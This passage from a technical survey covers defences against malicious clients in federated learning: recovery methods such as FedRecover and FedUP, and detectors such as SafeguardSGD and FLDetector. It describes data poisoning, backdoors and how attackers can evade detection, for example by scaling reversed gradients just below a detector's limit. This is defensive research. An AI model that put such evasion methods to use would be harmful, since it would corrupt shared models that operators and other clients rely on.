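With $b=0.3$ and 100 rounds, excluding the attacked clients after round 10 saves 27% of the traffic, compared with 15% after round 50 and 3% after round 90. The saving cannot exceed $b$, however early the server excludes them.

The same expression applies to the other two cases. With over-selection it is again the fraction of traffic saved, and with fixed places it is the fraction of all places that change from wasted to useful. For example, ten places per round over 100 rounds make 1,000 places. A perfect filter alone leaves 700 usable updates, and excluding the attacked clients after round 10 raises this to 970.

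Partial participation also delays exclusion, because the server receives updates from each client less often. If the server needs five updates from a client before deciding whether to exclude it, that takes five rounds with full participation. When the server selects ten of 50 clients at random, it takes 25 rounds on average, and the fraction falls from 28.5% to 22.5%.

Not all of this saving benefits the operator. An adversary that writes its updates directly may do no training, and if it does train, it uses its own computation. But a faulty client may be an honest user's phone that drains its battery computing useless updates. The server can save more than $b$ of its own computation if its filter compares every pair of clients, as Krum does. Fifty clients make 1,225 pairs and 35 make 595, so excluding 30% of the clients removes 51% of the comparisons.

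### Bad updates that stay in the model

Excluding an attacked client late wastes only places in training rounds and network traffic, as long as the filter catches every bad update. Any bad update it misses becomes part of the model, and excluding the client later does not remove it.

Honest training can undo some of the damage from a bad update. For example, a parameter might start at 0 and have a best value of 10, with honest training closing half the remaining gap each round. Without an attack, it reaches 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. If a bad update lowers it by 4 in the first round, it reaches 1, then 5.5, then 7.75. The difference between the two runs shrinks from 4 to 2 to 1, and the attack delays training by a little less than one round.

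Experiments with real models often show this kind of recovery. In *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024), attackers poisoned the first 120 rounds of training on CIFAR-10 and then left, and the later clean rounds corrected the effect. Poisoning the last 60 rounds did more harm. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) describes tests in which one or two clients sent bad updates continuously from round 30, 130 or 190 onward. Accuracy dropped and then partly recovered, and it tended to recover better from the earlier attacks. The server may therefore need only some extra rounds to recover from an attacker that leaves early, but it has no time to recover from one that stays until the end.

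Backdoors are harder to remove. Honest clients have no images with the attacker's trigger, so training on their data does little to change how the model responds to it. The damage can also go unnoticed until the model is in use. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this situation that starts from one input the deployed model has misclassified because of the attack, and uses stored models and updates to estimate how much each client contributed to the mistake. By then training is over ($\tau = T$), so exclusion saves none of the traffic, and the server still has a poisoned model.

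Subtracting the attacker's old updates does not restore the model that honest clients would have trained. In the example, the parameter stands at 5.5 after two rounds. Subtracting the bad update adds 4 and gives 9.5, but without the attack the parameter would have been 7.5. The subtraction overshoots because honest training has already repaired half the damage. *FedTrident* (2026) acknowledges this dependence between rounds and uses an approximation, subtracting the attacker's averaged past contributions. *SMTFL* (2025) also subtracts a removed client's past updates, which the system must have stored in encrypted form.

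### Rolling back a round

A damaged model is easiest to repair immediately after the bad round. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, propose FPP, a system that checks every new model and restores the previous one if the new one is much worse. They found that without this rollback, training may not regain its accuracy after a severe attack. They do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that a very large update can move a neural network to a point from which ordinary training steps cannot recover.

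Before each round, FPP sends the current model to a group of clients, which measure its loss on their own data. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server discards the current model and returns to the approved one. It also lowers the reputation of every client that trained in the bad round, which makes the server less likely to select them again.

In the main experiment, 12 clients trained a small network on synthetic data with six classes. In each round, nine clients evaluated the model, and the six with the highest losses trained it. Without an attacker, plain averaging and FPP both reached about 80% accuracy. When one of the 12 clients sent random noise, plain averaging failed completely, while FPP and the trimmed mean came close to 80%. The results were similar when the attacker reversed its update.

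FPP preserves the model, but each rollback discards all six updates, whereas a filter that recognises the attacker's update discards only that one. However, FPP can work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

The attacker's reputation, which fell from 1 to about 0.05, gives an idea of how often this happened. Each bad round multiplies a reputation by 0.85, so a fall that large takes about 18 bad rounds, and more if good rounds raise the reputation in between. With six clients per round, that is at least 108 local training runs lost to a single attacker.

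FPP also detects only sudden damage. The server compares each new model with the last one it approved, so an attacker that raises the loss by 20% per round stays below the threshold each time and doubles the loss in four rounds. A backdoor that barely affects the loss on clean data would also pass.

### FedRecover: retraining with estimated updates

Rolling back does not help if the attack began long before the server noticed it, or if nobody knows when it began. The server can then remove the attackers and train a new model from scratch, which takes as much work from the honest clients as the original training did. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces this work by having the server estimate most of the honest clients' updates.

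During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update from each round. After it detects the attackers, it starts again from the initial model and repeats the training without them. The new model soon differs from the old one, so the stored updates no longer fit exactly. FedRecover corrects them:

$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

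Here $\bar g_t^i$ is the gradient that client $i$ sent in round $t$ of the original training, $\bar w_t$ is the shared model at that time, and $\hat w_t$ is the new model. The matrix $\tilde H_t^i$ describes how the client's gradient changes with the parameters. Suppose the model has one parameter. The client sent a gradient of 2 when the parameter was 5, and the gradient rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in the parameter. If the parameter is 6 in the new model, the server estimates a gradient of 2.4.

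The server needs a few rounds of real client training to estimate $\tilde H_t^i$. By default, clients train in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five. The server also asks a client to train whenever its estimated update looks abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the regular schedule requires 20 + 197 + 5 = 222 rounds of training per client, 88.9% fewer than retraining. In one test, Cao and colleagues measured savings between 88.5% and 88.9% for individual clients, so the extra requests added very little training.

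They also prove that the estimation errors cannot build up without limit if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the recovered model and a retrained one, $\eta$ the step size, $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss and $M$ the largest error in an estimated update. Then

$$D_{t+1} \le \sqrt{1-\eta\mu}\; D_t + \eta M$$

Each round shrinks the existing gap and adds at most $\eta M$. Neural networks do not satisfy these conditions, so only experiments support using FedRecover on them.

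In one experiment, 100 clients trained on MNIST with the trimmed mean, and 40 of them planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the attack's success rate to 1%, with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover required 88% less client work on average than full retraining. Reusing the old updates without correction produced a model that did little better than guessing.

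FedRecover also tolerated detection mistakes. Its error stayed close to that of retraining when the server missed up to half of the attackers or wrongly removed up to half of the honest clients. The exception was plain averaging when the server missed 40% or more of the attackers.

The saving depends on how the clients train. In these experiments, clients processed only one small batch per round, whereas clients in federated learning usually process many. When Cao and colleagues retrained with 50 batches per round, retraining took 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much client computation. An operator with slow connections and fast clients might therefore prefer to retrain.

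The server also needs extra storage, up to 200 GB in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate about 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, even with a fairly small image model. The server must start storing updates before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

### FedUP: removing the weights that attackers changed most

Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, repair the existing model instead of starting again. Their method uses only the clients' models from the last round before exclusion:

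1. The server averages the attacked clients' models, and separately averages the honest ones.
2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages and multiplies the result by that weight's value in the shared model. This gives a high score to weights that matter to the model and on which the two groups disagree.
3. In each convolutional or fully connected layer of the honest average, it sets the highest-scoring weights to zero.
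4. The honest clients train the resulting model for a few more rounds to recover the useful knowledge that this step has removed.

The server zeroes about 10% of the weights in these layers when the data are IID and 3 to 6% when they are non-IID. It zeroes fewer with non-IID data because honest clients also disagree with one another, so the server is more likely to remove useful weights.

Romandini and colleagues tested 30 combinations of dataset, attack, data distribution and number of clients. FedUP needed one to four recovery rounds, while retraining took 19 to 75. These are four of the results with 20 clients on CIFAR-10. Attack success is the percentage of poisoned examples that the model gave the attacker's label.

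| Attack and data | Attacked clients | Test accuracy before and after (%) | Attack success before and after (%) | Recovery rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, IID | 6 | 80 → 78 | 60 → 5 | 2 | 42 |
| Label flipping, non-IID | 6 | 79 → 77 | 37 → 11 | 4 | 75 |
| Backdoor, IID | 9 | 75 → 74 | 93 → 3 | 3 | 37 |
| Backdoor, non-IID | 9 | 73 → 71 | 90 → 3 | 2 | 47 |

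A model retrained without the attackers made the same mistakes just as often, so the remaining 11% in the second row is not a failure of the method.

They also tested exclusion without repair by removing the attackers and letting the honest clients train for ten more rounds. The backdoor weakened but did not disappear, which supports the view that a server cannot always rely on later training to clean the model.

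The round counts somewhat favour FedUP, because the tables report the pruning percentage that worked best in each setting. A server would have to guess it, although Romandini and colleagues found that small deviations made little difference. They also propose an upper limit on recovery rounds, which is the retraining rounds multiplied by the fraction of weights removed. They state that this limit held in every case, but in the second row recovery took four rounds when the limit was three (3% of 75, rounded up).

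FedUP needs far less storage than FedRecover, but it requires recent models from both attackers and benign clients. When the server selects ten of 50 clients each round, a given attacker has only a 20% chance of being in the last round, so the server would have to keep each client's most recent model.

### Client work and total time

A repair method that spares the clients work may still take longer overall. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, timed several repair methods on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The attack had reduced the model's accuracy to 70.4%.

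A method called FAUN keeps the last ten updates from each detected attacker. The server uses a small clean dataset to work out how those updates could do the most damage, and subtracts the result from the model over ten rounds while the honest clients continue training. Ordinary training then continues for another 40 rounds.

| Method | Rounds in which honest clients train | Time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) |
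|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 200 | 406 | 97.8 |
| FedRecover | at least 42 | 790 | 92.7 |
| FAUN | 50 | 124 | 96.3 |

FedRecover's 42 rounds come from its default schedule. It required the least work from clients but took almost twice as long as retraining, because the server spent so much time estimating updates. Zhao and colleagues set FAUN's total at 50 rounds and gave the other methods 200, so part of FAUN's advantage comes from that choice.

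The order could change in a real federation, where a round takes much longer than the two seconds it took here. A round in Google's phone system takes two to three minutes. At that rate, retraining for 200 rounds would take seven to ten hours, while FedRecover's 42 rounds would take about one and a half to two hours, plus at most 13 minutes for the server's calculations.

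## Why can several rounds expose an attacker that one round cannot?

In the variance attack, the attackers estimate the average and standard deviation of the honest updates, then all send the average plus the same small fraction of a standard deviation. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a shift of 0.3 standard deviations with four attackers among ten clients. If honest values follow a normal distribution, about three quarters of them lie further from the average than that, so the attackers' value does not stand out in any single round.

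The attacker stands out once the server averages what each client has sent over many rounds. An honest client's value is too high in some rounds and too low in others, so over 100 rounds its average error falls to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The attacker's average error remains 0.3 standard deviations.

### Why single-round rules can fail to converge

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proves that ignoring history causes a lasting error. The theorem covers every rule whose result does not depend on which client sent which update in each round. This includes Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and any other rule that uses only the current round.

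Suppose 100 clients train a single parameter, and compare two federations:

- All 100 clients are honest. In each round, each client sends 20 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise, depending on which examples it draws. The honest average is 1.
- Ninety clients are honest and always send 0. The other ten are Byzantine, and in each round about five of them send 20, with the number varying as it would by chance. The honest average is 0.

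In both federations, the server receives about five 20s and ninety-five 0s per round. Without a record of who sent them, it cannot tell the two federations apart, so its estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of them, however many rounds it trains. With a record, it could soon tell them apart, because after ten rounds the 20s would have come from about 40 different clients in the honest federation but from no more than ten in the attacked one.

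The theorem puts a size on this error. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of Byzantine clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the honest updates and $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss $f$. For any such rule there is a strongly convex problem on which the model $x_t$ after $t$ rounds remains worse than the best model $x^\star$ by at least

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^\star) \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

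where $\Omega$ hides a constant. The same reasoning as in the example gives this formula. Attackers can disguise a bias of order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$ as honest noise, which moves the apparent minimum by $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}/\mu$. On a curve with curvature $\mu$, that costs about $\alpha\sigma^2/2\mu$ in loss. The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, so longer training does not help, although larger batches do because they reduce $\sigma^2$.

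This result is a worst case, and a single-round rule may do well on other problems. The theorem requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ Byzantine clients, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds. It assumes that honest clients send independent, unbiased estimates of the same gradient, that attackers can see everything the honest clients compute, and that the same clients are Byzantine in every round.

History helps only if identities are fixed. If the 20s came from a different set of clients in each round, the two federations would look alike again, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that the bound would then apply to every algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that single-round rules have an advantage here, because they work even if the Byzantine clients change between rounds, as long as the number in each round is limited.

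### Momentum and centred clipping

A server can use history without judging any client. Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of its latest gradient:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i$$

Here $g_i$ is client $i$'s new gradient and $\beta$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. The average covers roughly the last ten rounds with $\beta=0.9$ and roughly the last hundred with $\beta=0.99$. Averaging partly cancels the noise in honest clients' gradients but preserves an attacker's constant shift. If the true gradient barely changes over those rounds, the standard deviation of an honest client's momentum settles at about $0.23\sigma$ for $\beta=0.9$ and $0.07\sigma$ for $\beta=0.99$. A shift of $0.3\sigma$, well inside the normal spread of a single round, is then 1.3 standard deviations from the honest average for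 $\beta=0.9$ and 4.2 for $\beta=0.99$.

The server still needs a robust rule to combine these averages. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the median and Krum because both can fail even without an attacker. In one test on MNIST, each digit was half as common as the one before it, and 16 honest clients each computed gradients from one example at a time. The models trained with these rules learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75% of the data, so they reached just 75% accuracy.

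Their own rule, centred clipping, starts from a reference point $v$, usually the previous round's result. It shortens any vector that lies more than a radius $\tau$ from $v$ and averages the differences:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

For the same five values, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −32, with $v=1.0$ and $\tau=0.5$, the honest differences from $v$ are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The rule shortens the attacker's difference from −33 to −0.5. The average difference is −0.04, so the result is 0.96. One client can move the result from $v$ by at most $\tau/n$, here 0.1, however large its update is.

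Clipping alone does not stop the variance attack, because its small shifts lie within the clipping radius. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them attacking. Without momentum, every rule they tested, including centred clipping, lost a lot of accuracy under the variance attack. With momentum, centred clipping was nearly as accurate as training without attackers.

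They also prove that with momentum and a sufficiently robust rule, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\alpha\right)}$$

This falls to zero as training continues, but halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof for centred clipping covers only federations with up to 10% Byzantine clients, and the experiment had 20%.

The server never has to decide who is an attacker, so it cannot exclude an honest client by mistake. But it also never removes the attackers, so they continue to add traffic and cause honest updates to be lost until training ends.

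### How long a small shift takes to show

To exclude an attacker, the server has to collect evidence against a particular client. Suppose each honest client sends the true value of one parameter's gradient plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $t$ rounds, the sum of its errors is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. An attacker that adds a constant $\delta$ to each update accumulates $\delta t$. If the server flags any client whose sum is off by more than $3\sigma\sqrt{t}$, the shift alone reaches the limit when

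$$\delta t = 3\sigma\sqrt{t} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

For $\delta=0.3\sigma$ this takes 100 rounds. Halving the shift quadruples the wait:

| Rounds | Typical honest error | Limit | Accumulated shift, $\delta=0.3\sigma$ | Accumulated shift, $\delta=0.15\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1\sigma$ | $3\sigma$ | $0.3\sigma$ | $0.15\sigma$ |
| 25 | $5\sigma$ | $15\sigma$ | $7.5\sigma$ | $3.75\sigma$ |
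| 100 | $10\sigma$ | $30\sigma$ | $30\sigma$ | $15\sigma$ |
| 400 | $20\sigma$ | $60\sigma$ | $120\sigma$ | $60\sigma$ |

A cautious attacker does less harm per round but more in total before the server catches it. With the smaller shift, it contributes $60\sigma$ over 400 rounds instead of $30\sigma$ over 100, although honest training has more time to correct the damage.

If the server selects only a fifth of the clients each round, a given client will have taken part in 100 rounds after about 500 rounds of training.

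The limit also has to allow for repeated checks. With normally distributed noise, an honest client has about a 0.3% chance of exceeding $3\sigma\sqrt{t}$ in any one round, but the server checks every round, so the client's chance of exceeding the limit at some point is several times higher. A rule that almost never removes an honest client therefore needs a somewhat higher limit, which makes it slower to catch attackers.

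### SafeguardSGD

Allen-Zhu and colleagues turn this comparison into an algorithm, SafeguardSGD. The server starts with every client on a list of good clients and does the following in each round:

1. It receives a gradient from every client on the list.
2. It adds each gradient to two running sums for that client, one over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window. Each sum restarts from zero when its window ends.
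3. For each window, it looks for a client whose sum lies within a set distance of the sums of more than half of all clients. That client's sum serves as the reference, much like a median.
4. It permanently removes any client whose sum is more than twice the set distance from the reference in either window.
5. It averages the gradients of the clients that were on the list at the start of the round and updates the model. The gradient that gives an attacker away therefore still enters the model.

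The set distance grows with the square root of the number of rounds, apart from a logarithmic factor. The method requires two windows because the proof has two parts. The shorter window ensures that the loss keeps falling while the gradient is large. The longer window ensures that training does not get stuck at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall.

Restarting the sums limits how far a client can deviate after a period of good behavior. An earlier algorithm by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li summed gradients over the whole run, so a client that had behaved well could later deviate a lot without crossing the limit. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attacked it with four of ten clients, which multiplied their gradients by −5 for five consecutive passes through the training data and otherwise behaved honestly. The algorithm did not catch them, and one or two of these passes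 were enough to ruin the model.

SafeguardSGD keeps all honest clients with high probability. Let $u$ be a unit that scales with honest noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that every honest sum almost certainly stays within $4u$ of the true sum, so any two honest sums are at most $8u$ apart. They use $8u$ as the set distance, so the reference has more than half of all clients within $8u$. Since fewer than half are Byzantine, at least one of these clients is honest. The reference is therefore at most $8u+4u=12u$ from the true sum, and an honest client is at most $12u+4u=16u$ from the reference. The server does not remove the honest client because $16u$ is twice the set distance.

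There is no corresponding promise that the server will catch every attacker. One that stays within the limit can move its sum at most $28u$ from the true sum, so its average shift per round has to shrink as the window gets longer. The bound on the number of rounds allows for such attackers:

$$T = \tilde O\!\left(\left(\alpha^2 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{d\,\bigl(f(x_0)-\min f\bigr)}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

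Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $x_0$ is the starting model, $\varepsilon$ is the gradient size at which the model counts as nearly settled, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithms. With 100 clients, the factor $\alpha^2+1/n$ is 0.01 if all are honest, 0.02 if 10% are Byzantine and 0.10 if 30% are. Unlike the lower bound for single-round rules, this result covers non-convex losses such as those of neural networks.

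Detecting attackers over several rounds depends on assumptions that often fail in federated learning. All honest clients must draw from the same distribution. An honest client with only the digits 1 and 7 differs from the others in much the same direction every round, so the sum of its updates drifts away just as an attacker's does. Every remaining client must also send an update in every round, because even honest clients' sums would differ if they covered different rounds. Client identities must stay fixed, although the server can relax this requirement somewhat by periodically restoring all clients to the list.

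The noise must also be bounded. Karimireddy and colleagues object that this excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that their proof extends to noise whose extremes are about as rare as in a normal distribution, but this extension still excludes data that occasionally produce very large gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues also call permanently removing clients a high-risk decision.

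### SafeguardSGD under six attacks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them Byzantine. Each client sent one gradient per round, computed from ten images. Training lasted 70,000 rounds, or 140 passes through the data. The windows were 500 and 3,000 rounds long. Training with only the honest clients gave 91.7% accuracy.

The experiments compared SafeguardSGD with four single-round rules: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum and Zeno, which tests each update on ten examples held by the server. The experiments used four attackers, which exceeds Krum's limit, so they also tested Krum with three.

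| Attack | Attackers caught | SafeguardSGD accuracy (%) | Range for single-round rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance attack, shift of $0.3\sigma$ | 4 | 91.8 | 21–33 |
| Gradient × −1 (sign flipping) | 4 | 92.1 | 22–71 |
| Gradient × −0.7 | 1, 2 and 4 in three runs | 92.1 | 15–33 |
| Gradient × −0.6 | 0 | 89.3 | 12–74 |
| Label flipping | 0 | 92.4 | 32–92 |
| Gradients 1,000 rounds old | 0 | 91.4 | 29–79 |

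Under the variance attack, the server caught all four attackers within 150 rounds, which fits the scalar calculation well. After 100 rounds, the sums of two honest clients should be about $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\,\sigma \approx 14\sigma$ apart. An attacker that sends the exact average plus $0.3\sigma$ should be about $\sqrt{10^2+30^2}\,\sigma \approx 32\sigma$ from an honest client, or 2.2 times as far. In the experiment, honest clients were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart after 100 rounds, and attackers were at least 12.5 from any honest client. With so many parameters, distances between honest clients hardly vary, so the server could use a much tighter limit than three standard deviations. It removed clients that were about 1.5 times as far from the reference as a typical honest client.

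To evade SafeguardSGD, attackers reversed their gradients and scaled them by 0.6. The server never caught them, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two percentage points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same attack reduced accuracy by eight points, from 68% to 60%. The attack's strength is limited because six honest gradients and four reversed ones at 60% of their size still average to 36% of the true gradient. A slightly higher factor of 0.7 gave the server enough evidence to catch some of the attackers, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered.

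The server also missed every client that flipped labels or sent old gradients, but these attacks hardly affected accuracy. Allen-Zhu and colleagues compare label flipping to label smoothing, a standard technique that can improve a model by making its training labels less certain. Label flipping did more harm in the MNIST experiment by Yin and colleagues.

Single-round filtering could be worse than no defence. Under sign flipping, plain averaging reached 81.4%, ten points more than the best single-round rule. Krum and the two medians discard most of the honest information in each round, and Zeno's ten examples were too few to show reliably whether a client had reversed its gradient.

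A delay of 150 rounds is trivial in a run of 70,000, so the server could save almost all of the 40% of traffic that the attackers would have used. In a federated run of 200 rounds with full participation, the same delay would leave only 50 rounds and reduce the saving to 10%.

### FLDetector: comparing a client with its own past

An honest client with unusual data always looks different from the others, but its updates should still follow from one another. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use this to look for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one:

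$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The prediction uses the same kind of correction that FedRecover uses to estimate updates, where $\hat H^t$ describes how gradients change with the model's parameters $w$. An honest client should send an update close to the prediction, while a client that invents its updates probably will not.

The server then works out which clients to remove:

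1. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual update, and divides it by the total for all clients in that round.
2. It averages the result over the last ten rounds to get the client's suspicion score.
3. It tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and removes the group with the higher average score.
4. It restarts training from the beginning with the remaining clients.

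The server saves computation by estimating a single matrix for all clients from the recent history of the shared model. This estimate is accurate enough to rank clients but not to reconstruct their updates. When Cao and colleagues tried using a single matrix to repair poisoned models, the recovered model sometimes did little better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector with 28% of clients malicious and all clients participating in every round. They started the checks in round 50 because the first few dozen rounds can be unstable. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client holds one writer's characters, FLDetector found every attacker under all four attacks and all four aggregation rules. It also flagged some honest clients, at worst 20% of them (about 43 of 216) with plain averaging. With Krum or the median, it made no mistakes on this dataset, probably because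 a less corrupted shared model gives better predictions.

The correction for the model's movement was essential. Under a backdoor version of the variance attack on FEMNIST, FLDetector classified 93 to 100% of clients correctly. Predicting that each client would repeat its last update gave 23 to 49%. Scoring clients by the size of their updates gave 2 to 11%, so it mostly flagged honest clients.

Removing the attackers greatly improved the final model. On CIFAR-10 with the median, an untargeted attack reduced accuracy from 65.8% to 27.8%, and training with FLDetector restored it to 65.9%. The variance backdoor worked 95% of the time without FLDetector and 2% with it. The server had missed two of the 28 attackers, but the median could tolerate that many.

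Detection can be much faster than with SafeguardSGD. In a test on MNIST, attackers were active for 50 rounds out of every 100, starting in round 50, and FLDetector caught them at around round 60. But restarting means repeating all the rounds completed so far. If the server removes a fraction $b$ of the clients after round $\tau$ and then trains for the full $T$ rounds, the total traffic is lower than without exclusion only when

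$$\tau + (1-b)T < T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \tau < bT$$

For $b=0.28$ and $T=1{,}000$, the server must finish detection before round 280. Detection in round 60 saves 22% of the traffic.

FLDetector becomes less accurate when there are more attackers or when clients' data differ more. With 100 clients on CIFAR-10, its accuracy began to fall at about 30 attackers for the untargeted attack and about 20 for the variance backdoor. In Jia and colleagues' tests with non-IID data, it often failed to identify malicious clients accurately. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises existing detectors for misclassifying honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

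Even with better predictions, the test could miss some attackers. A client that trains faithfully on a fixed set of mislabelled images sends consistent updates, so it may well pass. An attacker can also adjust its update to stay near the prediction. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attack and found FLDetector still effective, because staying close to the prediction also weakens the attack.

A client that attacks only occasionally is harder to detect by adding up its updates. If it shifts its update by $0.3\sigma$ every third round, the average shift is $0.1\sigma$ and the scalar test needs 900 rounds instead of 100. But switching between honest and malicious updates makes the client less consistent. *STAR-FL* (2026) compares the direction of each client's update with a prediction from its earlier ones, and its tests include attackers that insert a backdoor trigger into their training data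 once every three rounds. It groups clients by how well the directions agree and flags the smaller group, which works only while attackers are in the minority.

### Watching the reported loss

All these methods require the server to process updates as large as the model. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, base detection on a single number per client, the average training loss that it reports after each round. The server calculates how much this has changed since the previous round:

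$$\Delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1}+\epsilon}$$

where $\ell_i^t$ is client $i$'s reported loss and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A fall from 0.80 to 0.72 is a change of 10%, while a jump from 0.80 to 2.40 is a change of 200%. The server flags a client if the change exceeds an upper threshold. It also flags one whose loss barely changes while still high, since that client may not be training at all.

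A flagged client gets a lower weight in the average for a fixed number of rounds, and each new anomaly restarts the count. This prevents an attacker from regaining full weight after one normal round, while an honest client with a temporary fault regains its full weight automatically.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method with five clients, one of them malicious, for 20 rounds on non-IID MNIST data. Final accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. They did not compare the method with any other defence. They describe the attack as manipulation of the reported loss, but plain averaging does not use the reported loss, so false reports alone cannot explain the drop to 41%. The malicious client must also have sent harmful updates, which they do not mention.

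The more basic weakness is that the client reports its own loss. The simulated attacker reported erratic losses, which is what the server looks for, but a real attacker could report a smoothly falling loss and send any update. The server also only lowers the weight of a client it flags, so that client still downloads the model and uploads an update in every round.

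## How can past verdicts decide which clients are selected next?

To keep a client out of a round altogether, the server must consult the client's record during selection. The simplest record is a count of past verdicts. A verdict is the filter's decision that a client's update in one round is good or bad. The server can use this count to block a client permanently once the evidence is strong enough (hard exclusion), or to gradually lower the client's chance of being selected (soft exclusion).

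### The filter in adaptive federated averaging

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, propose a method with hard exclusion. Its verdicts come from a single-round filter based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In each round, the server does the following:

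1. It averages the clients' models, giving more weight to clients with more examples and a better record.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and this average, then the mean, median and standard deviation of the similarities.
3. If the mean is below the median, it marks as bad every model whose similarity is more than $\xi$ standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it marks those more than $\xi$ standard deviations above the median.
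4. It removes the bad models, raises $\xi$ by 0.5 from its starting value of 2, and repeats until it finds no more.

A model can be rejected for being too similar to the average because a very large bad update can pull the average far toward itself. The honest clients' models then have low similarity to the average, while the attacker's has a similarity close to 1.

For example, suppose seven honest models have a similarity of 0.97 and three attacked ones 0.60. The mean is 0.86 and the standard deviation 0.17, so the limit is 0.97 − 0.34 = 0.63, and the server removes all three attacked models.

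The starting value of 2 suits this situation well. If the similarities form two tight groups a distance $d$ apart, with a fraction $b$ of the clients in the smaller group, their standard deviation is $d\sqrt{b(1-b)}$. Twice that is less than $d$ for any $b$ below one half, so the first pass catches the whole smaller group. With $\xi = 2.5$, it would do so only if that group held less than 20% of the clients. Real similarities are more spread out, however. Even in the two-group case, with $\xi = 2$ and 30% bad clients, the limit lies 92% of the way from the honest group to the bad one, so attacked models only slightly closer to the honest ones would pass.

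### When the server blocks a client

The server treats each client's reliability, the probability $g$ that it sends a good update, as an unknown number between 0 and 1. It describes what it knows about $g$ with a Beta distribution, which starts as Beta(3,3), centred on 0.5. Each good verdict adds one to the first parameter and each bad verdict adds one to the second. After $G$ good and $B$ bad verdicts,

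$$g \sim \text{Beta}(3+G,\; 3+B), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{3+G}{6+G+B}$$

The mean is the reliability weight in the average. The server blocks the client permanently once

$$\Pr(g \le 0.5) > 0.95$$

When the parameters are whole numbers, this probability equals the chance of getting at least $3+G$ heads in $5+G+B$ tosses of a fair coin. For five bad verdicts and no good ones, it is the chance of at least three heads in ten tosses, which is $1 - (1+10+45)/1024 = 0.945$.

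| Bad verdicts, with no good ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that reliability is at most 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.773 | 0.855 | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.967 |

The server therefore needs six bad verdicts to block a client, as five fall just short. Muñoz-González and colleagues nevertheless give five rounds as the minimum. They may have counted rounds from zero, or used a slightly weaker prior such as Beta(2,2), for which five verdicts are enough. They warn that a weaker prior also makes it easier to block honest clients.

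Blocking a client takes much longer when the filter's verdicts are mixed. If the filter marks a client's updates as bad in 60% of rounds, the server needs about 70 rounds to block the client. If the filter marks them as bad in fewer than half of rounds, the server will probably never block it.

### Which clients it blocked

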